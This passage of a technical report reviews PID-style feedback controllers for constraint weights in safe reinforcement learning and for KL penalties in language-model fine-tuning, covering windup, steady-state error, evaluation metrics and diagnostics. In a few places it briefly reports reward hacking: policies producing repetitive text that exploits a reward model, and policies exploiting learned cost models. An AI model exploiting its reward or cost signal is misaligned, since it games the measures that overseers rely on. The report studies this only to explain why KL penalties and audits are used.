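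At the limit of 400, the error was large enough for the PI controller's low gains to have an effect, and the results look quite different. The table gives the average cost at the end of training and its spread.

| Velocity task | Best fixed weight | Integral | PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
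| Ant | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

Both controllers had a much smaller spread than the fixed weight in every task, and PI control had the smallest in three of the four. This is probably the study's best argument for feedback. A fixed weight can give an average cost near 400 even when some runs are far below the limit and others far above it, whereas a controller corrects each run separately.

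*Saute RL* (2022) is harder to reconcile with the Safety Gym results, because it reports no significant difference between PID and integral control even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned the same average reward. The average cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with integral control and 19.9 for a policy with no constraint. Neither controller changed the car's behaviour much, so the task may be a poor test of damping, but it is still a case where tuning PID control brought little benefit. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

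*LOCU* (2026) repeats the gain sweep with several constraints at once, using sets of coefficients similar to those of Stooke and colleagues, and concludes that sensitivity to them remains a problem. However, each of its curves averages all runs that share one coefficient, whatever the other two are, so a curve for K_P = 1 mixes good and bad values of K_I. The results show that a badly chosen controller performs badly, but not how wide the range of good settings is. *CSPO* (2026) describes PID control as a way to reduce oscillation that requires tuning more settings.

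Gains may not transfer between learning algorithms either. In a small test with five seeds on one task, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and found a different trade-off between reward and cost. Reused experience also adds delay, which lowers the largest gain at which the loop stays stable.

The evidence for adding a proportional term is stronger than the evidence for any particular value of K_P. If the gradients are balanced and costs are on a similar scale to Safety Gym's, a K_P between 0.25 and 1 is a sensible starting point, but a new task still needs its own short sweep.

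### A controller that estimates the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce the tuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from industrial control. The controller treats all unknown effects, including noise and the policy's own learning, as one disturbance instead of modelling the system. It estimates this disturbance from the recent behaviour of the cost and adjusts the weight to cancel it.

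The method also replaces the fixed set point with a moving one, which begins at the current cost and approaches the real limit gradually. If the cost is steady at the start, the moving set point is

$$r(t) = d + (J_{C,0} - d)\,(1 + c\,t)\,e^{-c\,t}$$

where J_{C,0} is the starting cost and c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and c = 0.01 per update, the set point is about 80 after 100 updates, 55 after 200 and 28 after 500. The controller never sees a huge initial error, so it doesn't build up a huge weight. On the other hand, it deliberately tolerates violations early in training.

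Across a set of benchmark tasks, Zhang and colleagues report maximum reductions of 74% in how often the policy broke the limit, 89% in the size of the violations and 67% in average cost.

It is not obvious that the disturbance estimate deserves the credit. Let e be the gap between the cost and the moving set point. Zhang and colleagues show that their full rule is

$$\lambda = (k_1 + \omega k_2)\,e + (k_2 + \omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_1 \int e\,dt - \ddot r$$

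where k₁ and k₂ are feedback gains and ω sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control. For example, k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2 and ω = 5 give K_P = 11, K_D = 7 and K_I = 5. If the set point is constant, the last term is zero and nothing is left except PID control. Zhang and colleagues present this as proof that PID is a special case of their method, but it also means that a PID controller with matching gains and the same moving set point would do nearly the same thing. The right baseline is therefore a PID controller that also uses a moving set point.

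Their theorem about smaller estimation errors and less lag compares ADRC with integral control, so it does not show an advantage over PID either. They also derive a minimum for ω and argue that staying above it removes the need for trial and error. But the minimum depends on bounds for how strongly the disturbance reacts to the cost and how fast it changes, and nobody knows those bounds for a neural network policy. Choosing a very large ω to be safe also raises the derivative gain, which amplifies noise.

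The moving set point is still worth borrowing. It takes one line of code, works with any of the controllers in this report, and addresses the large error at the start of a run, when the policy is usually furthest from its target.

### What to report about a loop

The average cost at the end of training is a poor measure of a controller. Suppose the limit is 25, and one run alternates between costs of 15 and 35 while another stays at 25. Both average 25, but over 1,000 updates the first run accumulates 5,000 units of violation and is never within 10% of the limit, while the second accumulates none and is always within 10%.

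Evaluating a controller requires both the summed violation and the share of updates in which the cost is within some band around the set point. A weight that is far too high gives a summed violation of almost zero, but it also keeps the cost well below the limit, so the robot earns less reward than it could. A low share of updates within the band reveals this problem. For an upper limit, an engineer should count time below the band as a fault only while the weight is above zero, because a policy that is safe without any penalty needs no correction.

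A report of the spread over seeds should include the number of runs that end above the limit. Spoor and colleagues note that a method can look safe on average while individual runs break the constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit. They also recommend testing every method at several limits, because the best method changed with the limit even within one task.

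Rare bad episodes need to be measured separately from the average. In the car task from *Saute RL*, PID control had a lower average cost than integral control, but 1% of its episodes had a cost above 83, compared with 64 for integral control. Someone worried about the worst episodes might therefore choose integral control despite its higher average cost.

Reward is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the natural baseline is the best fixed weight. In the four-task study, integral control matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different path that training takes when the weight can change. But this comparison takes a lot of computing time. With 25 weights, ten seeds per weight and about 23 processor-core hours per run, it requires around 5,750 core-hours per task.

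The best fixed weight can also be a misleading baseline. Spoor and colleagues chose it from a smoothed curve, and training with it on one navigation task gave a cost of 4.75, far below the limit of 25. On the Ant task at the same limit, the fixed weight gave an average reward of −2,602 with a spread of 6,697, while integral control earned 3,387 with a spread of 23. A controller may beat such a baseline mostly because a few of the fixed-weight runs failed. Before using a fixed weight as the standard, an engineer should retrain with it, check that its cost is close to the limit, and try neighbouring weights if it is not.

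Finally, researchers should report which policy they score. Spoor and colleagues compared the peak performance that each controller reached during training, reasoning that an engineer can save and deploy the best policy. This makes oscillation look less harmful, because an oscillating run passes through good policies. But the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck, so the saved policy needs to be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on its measured cost.

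## Drift, windup and missed set points

A loop that doesn't oscillate can still hold the wrong value, react too late or lose its effect on the policy. These faults often leave smooth training curves, so they are easier to overlook than oscillation.

### Steady-state error

Suppose a policy's entropy falls by 0.001 nats per update on its own, and each unit of bonus for entropy raises it by 0.02 per update. (A bonus is a penalty with a negative weight.) A proportional controller with a gain of 1 sets the bonus equal to the shortfall. At the set point there is no shortfall and therefore no bonus, so the entropy keeps falling. It settles 0.05 below the set point, where the bonus adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per update and cancels the fall. In general,

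$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{drift per update}}{K_P \times \text{effect of one unit of correction}}$$

A gain of 5 reduces the gap to 0.01, but no gain removes it. Above a gain of 50, the entropy in this example jumps across its resting point at every update, and above 100 each jump is larger than the last.

An integral term closes the gap because its running total can supply the bonus of 0.05 when the error is zero. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.005, the loop is critically damped. If the entropy starts at the set point, it dips by about 0.037 over the first 100 updates and then returns.

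Integral control can also leave a constant gap if the weight the task requires keeps growing, as it may while the agent learns to earn reward. Each update raises the weight by K_I times the error, so if the required weight rises by m per update, the error settles at m/K_I. With m = 0.001 and K_I = 0.0001, the cost stays 10 above its limit. Raising K_I to 0.001 reduces the gap to 1.

When a proportional controller enforces an upper limit on a cost, steady-state error should leave the cost above the limit, because the controller keeps the weight positive only while the cost is over it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, trained a simulated car with proportional control alone and attributed the car's low reward to steady-state error. But a cost above the limit normally comes with more reward, so something else, such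 as a noisy weight, probably contributed.

### Windup

Suppose a robot's cost cannot fall below 0.30 and the limit is 0.25. With K_I = 0.1 and the cost stuck at 0.30, integral control adds 0.005 to the weight at every update, or 5 over 1,000 updates. The engineer then notices the mistake and raises the limit to 0.35. The error becomes −0.05, so the weight falls by 0.005 per update. If the cost stays at 0.30, the weight takes 1,000 updates to return to zero. Until the weight has fallen most of the way, the robot gives up reward to stay further below the limit than it has to.

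When the limit is unreachable, a plot shows the weight climbing in a straight line while the cost stays flat, then descending in another straight line after the limit changes. A weight tracking a growing requirement also climbs steadily, with a constant error. Doubling K_I distinguishes the two cases because it halves the error if the requirement is growing and leaves it unchanged if the limit is unreachable.

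Windup can also happen when the policy can reach the limit but takes a long time to do so. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained networks that could keep only a set share of their parameters. Every target was achievable, but the weight grew as violations accumulated while the network was still losing parameters. The weight was still high when the network met its target, so the network lost more parameters than necessary.

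The running total can also wind up in the other direction. Suppose the cost limit is 25, a robot's cost averages 18 for 200 updates, and K_I is 0.01. Without a floor, the running total's contribution falls to −14. If the cost then jumps to 35, that contribution rises by only 0.1 per update, so the weight stays at zero for 140 updates while the cost is 10 over the limit. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by stopping the running total from falling below zero, but their rule has no upper cap.

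### Remedies for windup

The simplest remedy is a cap, but it stops the accumulation only if it applies to the stored value. The plain integral rule stores the weight, so capping the weight is enough. PI and PID controllers usually store a separate running total and calculate the weight from it. If the code caps only the weight, the total keeps growing. In the example above, with a cap of 1, the total still reaches 5. After the limit changes, the weight stays at 1 for 800 updates and starts to fall only once the total has come down to 1.

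OmniSafe's PID code can behave either way, depending on two normalisation options. With diff_norm on, it caps both the total and the weight at 1. With sum_norm on, it caps neither. With both options off, it caps only the weight, so the total can keep growing after the weight reaches its cap, which is windup.

Another method is to stop adding errors to the running total while the weight is at its bound. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this rule for ordinary PID control, and *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) uses it in a loop that steers a language model's internal activations. The code should still add errors that reduce the total. Otherwise, a purely integral controller can step slightly past its cap and get stuck there.

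*Back-calculation*, which *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes as one of the earliest remedies, feeds the difference between the clipped and unclipped outputs back into the running total. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, use a related rule for upper limits. In discrete form, with M as the stored memory and a as a rate between 0 and 1, it is

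$$\lambda_k = \max(0,\; M_k + K_P\, e_k)$$

$$M_{k+1} = M_k + a\,(\lambda_k - M_k)$$

While the weight is positive, the memory changes by aK_P times the error, so this is PI control with K_I = aK_P. When the weight is zero, the memory shrinks by a fraction a at each update and never becomes negative. Adding an upper cap to the first line also prevents windup at the upper limit, because the memory then always moves towards the capped weight. Centorrino and colleagues prove that the continuous-time version converges for convex problems, which do not include training neural networks. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) also updates the memory using the gap between the clipped weight and the stored one, rather than the raw violation.

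The table applies the main remedies to the example, with K_I = 0.1 and caps of 1.

| Remedy | Highest weight | Updates to return to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,000 |
| Cap on the weight only | 1 | 1,000 |
| Cap on the running total | 1 | 200 |
| Reset once the limit is met | 5 | 1 |
| Leaky integral (1% leak per update) | 0.5 | 69 |

### Resetting the weight

The restart method in the earlier sparsity test sets the weight to zero once a layer meets its limit. It comes from Gallego-Posada and colleagues, who call it a *dual restart* and justify it with game theory. If one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the weight to maximize the penalty, the opponent's best response to a satisfied limit is a weight of zero.

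The weakness of this argument is that most useful limits are tight, so the correct weight is positive even when the policy is exactly on the limit. After a reset, the cost rises again and the controller has to rebuild the weight from zero. Sohrabi and colleagues add that rounding errors, or a limit that the policy meets only briefly, can wrongly trigger a reset. The lucky batches are also common near the limit. If a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit and the noise is independent and symmetric, the measured cost is below the limit in half of all batches. The chance of ten updates without a reset is then about 1 in 1,000, so the weight can hardly grow.

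If the cost is noisy, an engineer could require 20 consecutive readings below the limit before a reset, but this would bring back some of the delay that the reset was supposed to remove.

### A leaky integral brings the gap back

A leaky integral gradually forgets old errors. Zhang and colleagues (2022) call their version weighted-average PID. They introduced it because a tight limit and an unsafe starting policy make the ordinary total grow very quickly. Their update is

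$$I_{k+1} = I_k + w\,(e_k - I_k)$$

where w is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.01, the total keeps 99% of its old value and adds 1% of the new error. It is an average of past errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however long the violation lasts. (The leaky row in the table uses w = 0.01 and K_I = 10, so that a new error moves the weight as much as it does in the other rows.)

If the error settles at a constant value e, the total settles at e too. The weight is then

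$$\lambda = K_P\, e + K_I\, e = (K_P + K_I)\, e$$

This is proportional control with a gain of K_P + K_I, so it has the same steady-state error. In the entropy example, which needs a bonus of 0.05, gains of K_P = 1 and K_I = 1 leave a gap of 0.025, while an ordinary integral term would leave none.

If a plain running total loses a fraction ℓ at each update, the equivalent gain is K_P + K_I/ℓ. A smaller leak leaves a smaller gap, but old errors affect the total for longer. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.005 in the entropy example, a leak of 1% leaves a gap of 0.033, and a leak of 0.1% leaves 0.008. A leak makes sense when a small constant error is acceptable, but a cap on the total is better when the set point has to be exact.

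In Zhang and colleagues' test on the simulated car, with a cost limit of 25, the controller using the weighted average met the limit and earned good reward, while ordinary PID control often broke the limit and had erratic reward. This suggests that the ordinary total gave too much weight to old errors, but the comparison covers only one task, and a cap or a smaller K_I might have worked as well. While exploring, the agent also chose the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost, which probably reduced the weight it needed and therefore the steady-state error.

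The equation above is better to implement than the paper's pseudocode, which replaces w(e − I) with w · max(0, e − I). With that change, the total can rise but never fall, so windup is permanent.

### How high to set a cap

A cap that is too low prevents the controller from reaching the set point. If holding the set point requires a weight of 3 and the cap is 2, the cost stays above its limit for the whole run. A short sweep of fixed weights can show where to set the cap.

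Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) set their caps this way in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy is a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that uses its record of past episodes to adapt to a new task without changing its parameters. A weight λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, the controller raises λ if the episode's cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under.

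Before deployment, the researchers tried fixed weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on training tasks. They capped the controller's weight at the largest tested value up to which the average final reward stayed above 75% of its value at λ = 0. The caps were 1 in a grid world, 10 and 30 in two navigation tasks, and 10 and 30 in two running tasks. They also set the controller's step size equal to the cap, so the same rule works on all five scales. On the training tasks, the average weight peaked at between 25% and 46% of the cap and then slowly declined, so the cap was not the main limit on the weight, although it may have mattered in individual deployments.

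The rule limits how much the weight can reduce the reward, but it doesn't show whether a weight below the cap can bring the cost within budget. The engineer can check this by also plotting the cost in the same sweep. During a run, a weight that stays at its cap while the cost is still over budget should trigger an alarm, because the controller can't raise the weight any further.

### An idle weight

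When a policy is well within an upper limit, the weight is correctly zero, but integral control starts to raise it only after the policy has exceeded the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost is rising by 0.5 per update, K_I is 0.01, and the weight has no effect until it reaches 1. The weight starts to grow when the cost passes 25. The excess adds up to 100 after 20 updates, which brings the weight to 1, but by then the cost is 35. With a set point of 20 instead of 25, the weight would reach 1 at a cost of 30, which halves the overshoot. But the robot would also have to stay below 20 when nothing is wrong.

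A derivative term can raise the weight earlier without lowering the set point, provided that the cost rises clearly above the noise. The weight can also start at a positive value taken from an earlier run on a similar task, which helps most when the policy is likely to be unsafe at the start. In Kwon and colleagues' method, the weight starts every deployment at zero and cannot change until the first episode is over. Deployments in the running tasks last only ten episodes, so the weight does not correct the policy's behaviour for a tenth of each deployment. Violations became less frequent after the first episode in all five environments, though this was probably due partly to the policy's growing record of the task.

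### Loss of authority

A controller has authority over a quantity if changing the weight changes the quantity. Authority usually shrinks as the weight grows, because fewer costly actions are left to remove. Kwon and colleagues give an exact formula for their policy. If $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of the next action and the policy's record of past episodes is held fixed, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat c] = -\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)$$

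The weight therefore works only as long as the policy still chooses among actions with different predicted costs. Suppose two actions have predicted costs of 0 and 1, and the policy originally chooses each half of the time. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average predicted cost from 0.50 to 0.27, but raising it from 5 to 10 lowers the average by less than 0.01.

The formula covers only the predicted cost of the next action. Different actions lead the robot into different situations, so the actual cost of an episode can go up. This happened in a running task where a four-legged robot had to stay below a hidden speed limit. Compared with a weight of zero, the controller reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but raised the average excess across all episodes from 1.56 to 2.23. Episodes that went over budget exceeded it by an average of about 7 without the weight and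 about 12 with it. If the controller measures average cost, it can push the cost up further, because a higher cost raises the weight, which raises the cost again.

A very large weight can also ruin the policy. Even if the code divides the gradient by 1 + λ, reward almost disappears from the objective, and the robot may lose its ability to do the task. When this happens, the weight rises and reward falls while the cost stays flat or increases. The remedy is to cap the weight near the point where the cost stops falling, then look for another way to reduce the cost, such as a better cost estimate or a different set of available actions.

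Raising a weight can have little effect over a wide range and then suddenly have a large one. In one of Gallego-Posada and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier kept more than 80% of its parameters as the fixed weight rose by several orders of magnitude, then abruptly kept less than 40%. An engineer who tested only small weights would have concluded that the weight had no effect. Their adaptive weight still reached the intended targets consistently, with oscillations that soon settled.

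### Sensor drift

A controller can only hold the measured value at the set point. If the measurement is wrong, the true value will miss the set point by the same amount, and integral action will keep it there. A constant bias is fairly harmless, because the engineer can measure it once and shift the set point. The bias is harder to handle when it changes with the policy.

For example, suppose a cost estimate is accurate at the start of training, but the robot gradually adopts movements whose cost the estimate understates by 20%. With a limit of 25, the controller keeps the estimated cost at 25 while the true cost rises to 31.25. The estimated cost and the weight both look steady, so plots of them don't show the problem.

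Old data can cause this, because many algorithms estimate cost from stored experience, most of which comes from earlier policies. Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that such estimates can lead an agent to misjudge whether it is within its limit. They trained the agent to predict the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average, and violations fell. But they changed the reward estimate in the same way, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better cost estimates.

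Discounting can also change the measured cost. If later costs count 1% less per step, a collision at step 100 counts only 37% as much as one at the start, so a policy that only postpones its collisions would appear safer. Stooke and colleagues fed undiscounted costs to their controller, which avoids this. Smoothing also makes the measurement inaccurate while the cost is changing. A moving average with a factor of 0.95 is 9.5 too low when the cost rises by 0.5 per update. KL estimates can be biased too, and a policy may learn to exploit a learned cost model.

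The remedy is an occasional audit, in which the engineer runs the current policy on fresh episodes, measures the cost with the most reliable available method, and plots its difference from the controller's reading over training. The audit needs enough episodes to detect the bias. If costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3, which is enough to notice a true cost of 31 when the limit is 25, but not one of 27.

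### Finding the fault

The most informative test is to continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the controller running and one with the weight fixed at its recent average. If the cost swings in the first copy but settles in the second, the fault is in the control loop, and the engineer should check the gains and the delay. If the cost swings in both, the fault lies elsewhere, such as in an unstable critic or a learning rate that is too high for the policy.

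A slow, one-way drift in the frozen copy may simply be the effect of reward learning, which the controller was meant to counteract. If no fixed weight gives the desired policy, as in the earlier example with policies A, B and C, the frozen copy may settle on one of the extremes. That would seem to suggest that the control loop is at fault, but changing its gains alone may not produce an acceptable final policy.

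A second test is to train two runs from the same checkpoint, each with the weight fixed at a different value. The difference in cost between the runs shows how strongly the weight affects cost, and the time until their cost curves separate shows the delay.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and weight both flat, cost above the limit | Steady-state error from proportional control or a leak | Add a small integral term or remove the leak; the gap should close |
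| Cost flat above the limit, weight rising in a straight line | Unreachable limit, or a growing requirement | Double K_I; the gap halves only if the requirement is growing |
| Weight at its cap, cost above the limit | Cap too low, or an unreachable limit | Raise the cap in a copy of the run |
| Cost well below the limit, weight positive and falling slowly | Windup | Reduce the running total in a copy; reward should recover |
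| Weight at zero until the cost shoots past the limit | Idle weight | Start with a positive weight or lower the set point |
| Weight rising, reward falling, cost flat or rising | Loss of authority | Hold the weight at two values and compare the costs |
| Calm training curves, but fresh episodes exceed the limit | Sensor drift | Audit several checkpoints and plot the bias |
| Cost and weight swinging a quarter of a cycle apart | Poorly damped integral control | Freeze the weight; the swings should die out |

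## Holding a language model near its reference model

The first feedback loops in language-model training controlled a KL divergence instead of a safety cost. A reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, is reliable only on text similar to what people rated. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever text scores highest, which can be far outside that range. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without a KL penalty, it continued passages from novels with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

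To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the score of each response y to a prompt x:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score and ρ is the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is KL(π, ρ). The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook for Lambert's course, notes that it can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. The penalty also keeps responses varied. In tasks where people judged only style, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

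For a fixed β, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^{r/β} and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1. The KL that a given β produces is therefore hard to predict.

A KL set point is easier to interpret. Suppose a policy produces only responses with some feature, such as a happy ending, and otherwise behaves like the reference. If a share q of the reference's responses have the feature, the KL is −ln q. Ziegler and colleagues used set points of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. With 6 nats, a feature found in one in 400 of the reference's responses could appear in every response. With 10 nats, the same is true of a feature found in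 one in 22,000.

### Two controllers, two measured quantities

PPO's doubling rule and Ziegler and colleagues' 2% rule both adjust β to hold a KL divergence at a set point, but the two rules control different KL divergences.

| | PPO (2017) | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from | The policy just before the update | The model at the start of training |
| Order | KL(old, new) | KL(new, reference) |
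| Unit | Per action | Per response |
| Set points | 0.003 to 0.03 | 6 to 10 |

PPO's set point limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not how far it moves over many. Suppose a robot policy draws its actions from a bell curve of fixed width, and each update moves the curve by 0.01 nats. KL here grows with the square of the distance the curve moves, so 100 updates in the same direction take the policy 100 nats from its starting point, while 100 updates that alternate in direction return it to where it began.

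Schulman and colleagues compared their adaptive penalty with fixed penalties and with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. They used seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best clipping setting scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With so few runs and no error bars, the adaptive penalty's small lead over the fixed one is weak evidence that it works better. Clipping became the standard version of PPO.

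The two rules also adjust β at very different speeds. Suppose the set point is 6 and the measured KL is 12. PPO's rule doubles β in one update, because 12 is above its band's upper limit of 9. Ziegler and colleagues' rule raises β by its maximum of 2% per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates if the KL stays above 7.2.

The slower rule makes sense for distance from a fixed reference because that distance builds up over many updates and takes many to undo. Ziegler and colleagues' style runs had nearly 2,000 batches, so 35 updates were less than 2% of a run.

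But this rule is subject to integral windup at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference, so the KL is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the KL takes 100 updates to approach the set point, β will have dropped to 13% of its initial value by then, and will need about another 100 updates at its maximum rate of increase to recover. Meanwhile, the KL can overshoot the set point by a wide margin. Keeping β constant until the KL first reaches the set point would avoid this.

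Later users had trouble with adaptive β. In a test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward of PPO with an adaptive β starting at 0.05 began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward, which is what would happen if the controller adjusted β too late. But the paper proposes a rival method, so there was little reason to tune this version of PPO carefully. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used an adaptive β, but still searched for a good starting value between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. The paper reports that higher KL values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

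### Estimating KL from samples

Trainers estimate KL by averaging log-ratios over sampled responses, and a single log-ratio can be negative even though KL never is. Suppose the reference splits evenly between two words, while the earlier policy picks them with probabilities 80% and 20%. The common word has a log-ratio of 0.47 and the rare one has −0.92. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average to the true KL of 0.19, but one sample in five is negative. The average of 16 samples is negative about 8% of the time.

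A negative KL reading lowers β, because the controller treats it as a KL far below the set point. Clipping limits the drop. With a set point of 6, a reading of −3 lowers β by 2%, the same as a reading of 4. Without clipping, β would fall by 15%, and PPO's rule would halve it.

Clipping introduces its own bias when the noise is skewed, because rare batches with a very large KL hardly affect the controller. If nine batches in ten have a KL of 5.4 and the tenth has a KL of 30, the average is 7.9, well above the set point of 6. But the clipped errors are −0.1 nine times and +0.2 once, so the controller lowers β overall.

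Lambert lists less noisy estimators, including k3, which uses ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π) for each sample. In the two-word example, this gives 0.095 for the common word and 0.584 for the rare one. The average is still 0.19, no sample is negative, and the standard deviation falls from 0.55 to 0.20.

Trainers also have to choose whether to measure KL per response or per token. A policy that differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token accumulates 5 nats over 100 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000. If responses grow longer during training, a per-response set point therefore forces the policy closer to the reference at every token. The choice also affects the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a per-response penalty weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, while a per-token penalty uses only the token's own. The per-response penalty therefore discourages an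 ordinary word that leads into unusual text.

### A PID corridor in Pixelis

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools for cropping, tracking and reading text. A controller keeps the KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20, with a set point of 0.15:

$$\beta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\beta_k\,[\,1 + K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D (e_k - e_{k-1})\,],\; 0.001,\; 100\big)$$

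The gains are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Zhou clips the running total I to the range from −5 to 5, which limits windup. Zhou also smooths the KL with a factor of 0.9, divides the error by the set point, and turns off the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

This controller is much faster than Ziegler and colleagues'. If the smoothed KL stays at 0.30 for five updates, the proportional and integral terms multiply β by 6.4, while the 2% rule multiplies it by 1.1.

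The formula differs from ordinary PID control because, like the other multiplicative rules, it adds up errors in the logarithm of β. The K_P term therefore acts as integral control, the K_D term acts as proportional control, and the K_I term adds up a running total of the errors. In the example, that total has reached 5 after five updates. Even if the KL then returned to 0.15 and stayed there, β would keep growing by 25% per update. β can settle between its bounds only once the total is back at zero, so after a period above the set point, the KL has to spend time below it. Setting K_I to zero would remove this forced overshoot, and the K_P term would still prevent steady-state error.

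The model also keeps learning while in use, without labels, by treating the answer most of its attempts agree on as correct. Over 8,000 such updates on images with altered lighting and motion, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. The median KL was 0.16, and 95% of readings were at or below 0.19. When Zhou removed KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed.

That ablation supports having some KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty needs a PID controller, since a constant β might have worked as well. Zhou also states in the implementation notes that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than proportional updates, but gives no comparison to support this. The controller doesn't fully explain the narrow range either. When a simple majority vote replaced the confidence-weighted one, the median KL was 0.22, outside the corridor, although Zhou describes the comparisons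 as using the same corridor.

During this phase, the reference is a moving average of the policy, and the average keeps 99% of its old value at each update. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, it stays a constant distance from this average, however far it moves. The loop therefore limits the speed of learning, as PPO's does, but the policy could still end up far from the model that Zhou originally trained.

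### Two loops in DualLoop-DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It still has a coefficient, β, that sets how strongly training keeps the model near its reference model. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β in response to two signals.

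A slow loop multiplies a baseline β by exp(0.01 · ẽ) at each step, where ẽ = (smoothed KL − 0.04) / 0.04 is the relative error from the set point of 0.04. It makes no change when the error is below 10%, and it keeps the baseline between 0.05 and 2. A fast loop then multiplies the baseline by 1 + 4H, where H measures how uncertain the model is about the current batch, so at H = 0.5 the β for that batch is three times the baseline. The fast loop has no set point, so it is closer to a schedule than to feedback control.

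Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 300 pairs for 120 steps. Two language models judged the responses and preferred DualLoop-DPO to a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. Removing the KL smoothing lowered the win rate to 78%, and removing the fast loop or the bounds on β lowered it to 80%. Removing the 10% dead zone made little difference. These ablations are more direct evidence than Zhou's because each removes one part of the controller.

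The DualLoop-DPO results are still weak evidence because they come from one seed and no human raters. The judges also disagreed about how large the advantage was. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) picks a β for each training example by estimating how the model would behave at slightly different values. One judge preferred DualLoop-DPO to this method 91% of the time, and the other 64%. It is also odd that DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed β of 0.2 by such a wide margin, since it beat the untrained model 87% of the time and the fixed β had beaten the untrained model in 92% and 84% of comparisons in an earlier test on 50 prompts. On a safety test, the judges preferred the untrained model to DualLoop-DPO about 70% of the time.

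The slow loop may also push in the wrong direction. Chai argues that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift, yet the slow loop raises β when drift is too high. A higher β can either enlarge or shrink updates. If M is the model's current margin between the preferred and rejected response, the gradient is proportional to β/(1 + e^{βM}). Raising β increases this while βM is below about 1.28 and decreases it above that. Late in a long run, a higher β should therefore shrink updates, but in the first steps it enlarges them, so the loop could increase the drift it is meant to correct. A 120-step run may well spend much of its time in that early phase. Chai's results are win rates, which don't show whether the KL stayed near 0.04.

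### Why trainers moved away from the controller

Even Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β for their summarisation models, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The software that Lambert points to reflects the return to a small fixed β or no KL term. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a constant β of 0.05. Some libraries still include the adaptive rule, such as PyTorch's TorchRL, which implements it as *AdaptiveKLController*.

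One reason is that many reasoning models now train on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert considers such rewards much harder to over-optimise than a reward model, so a penalty that guards against errors in the reward is less useful, and it slows learning. He reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement and that recent Kimi models use no reference model at all. When he and his colleagues trained TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

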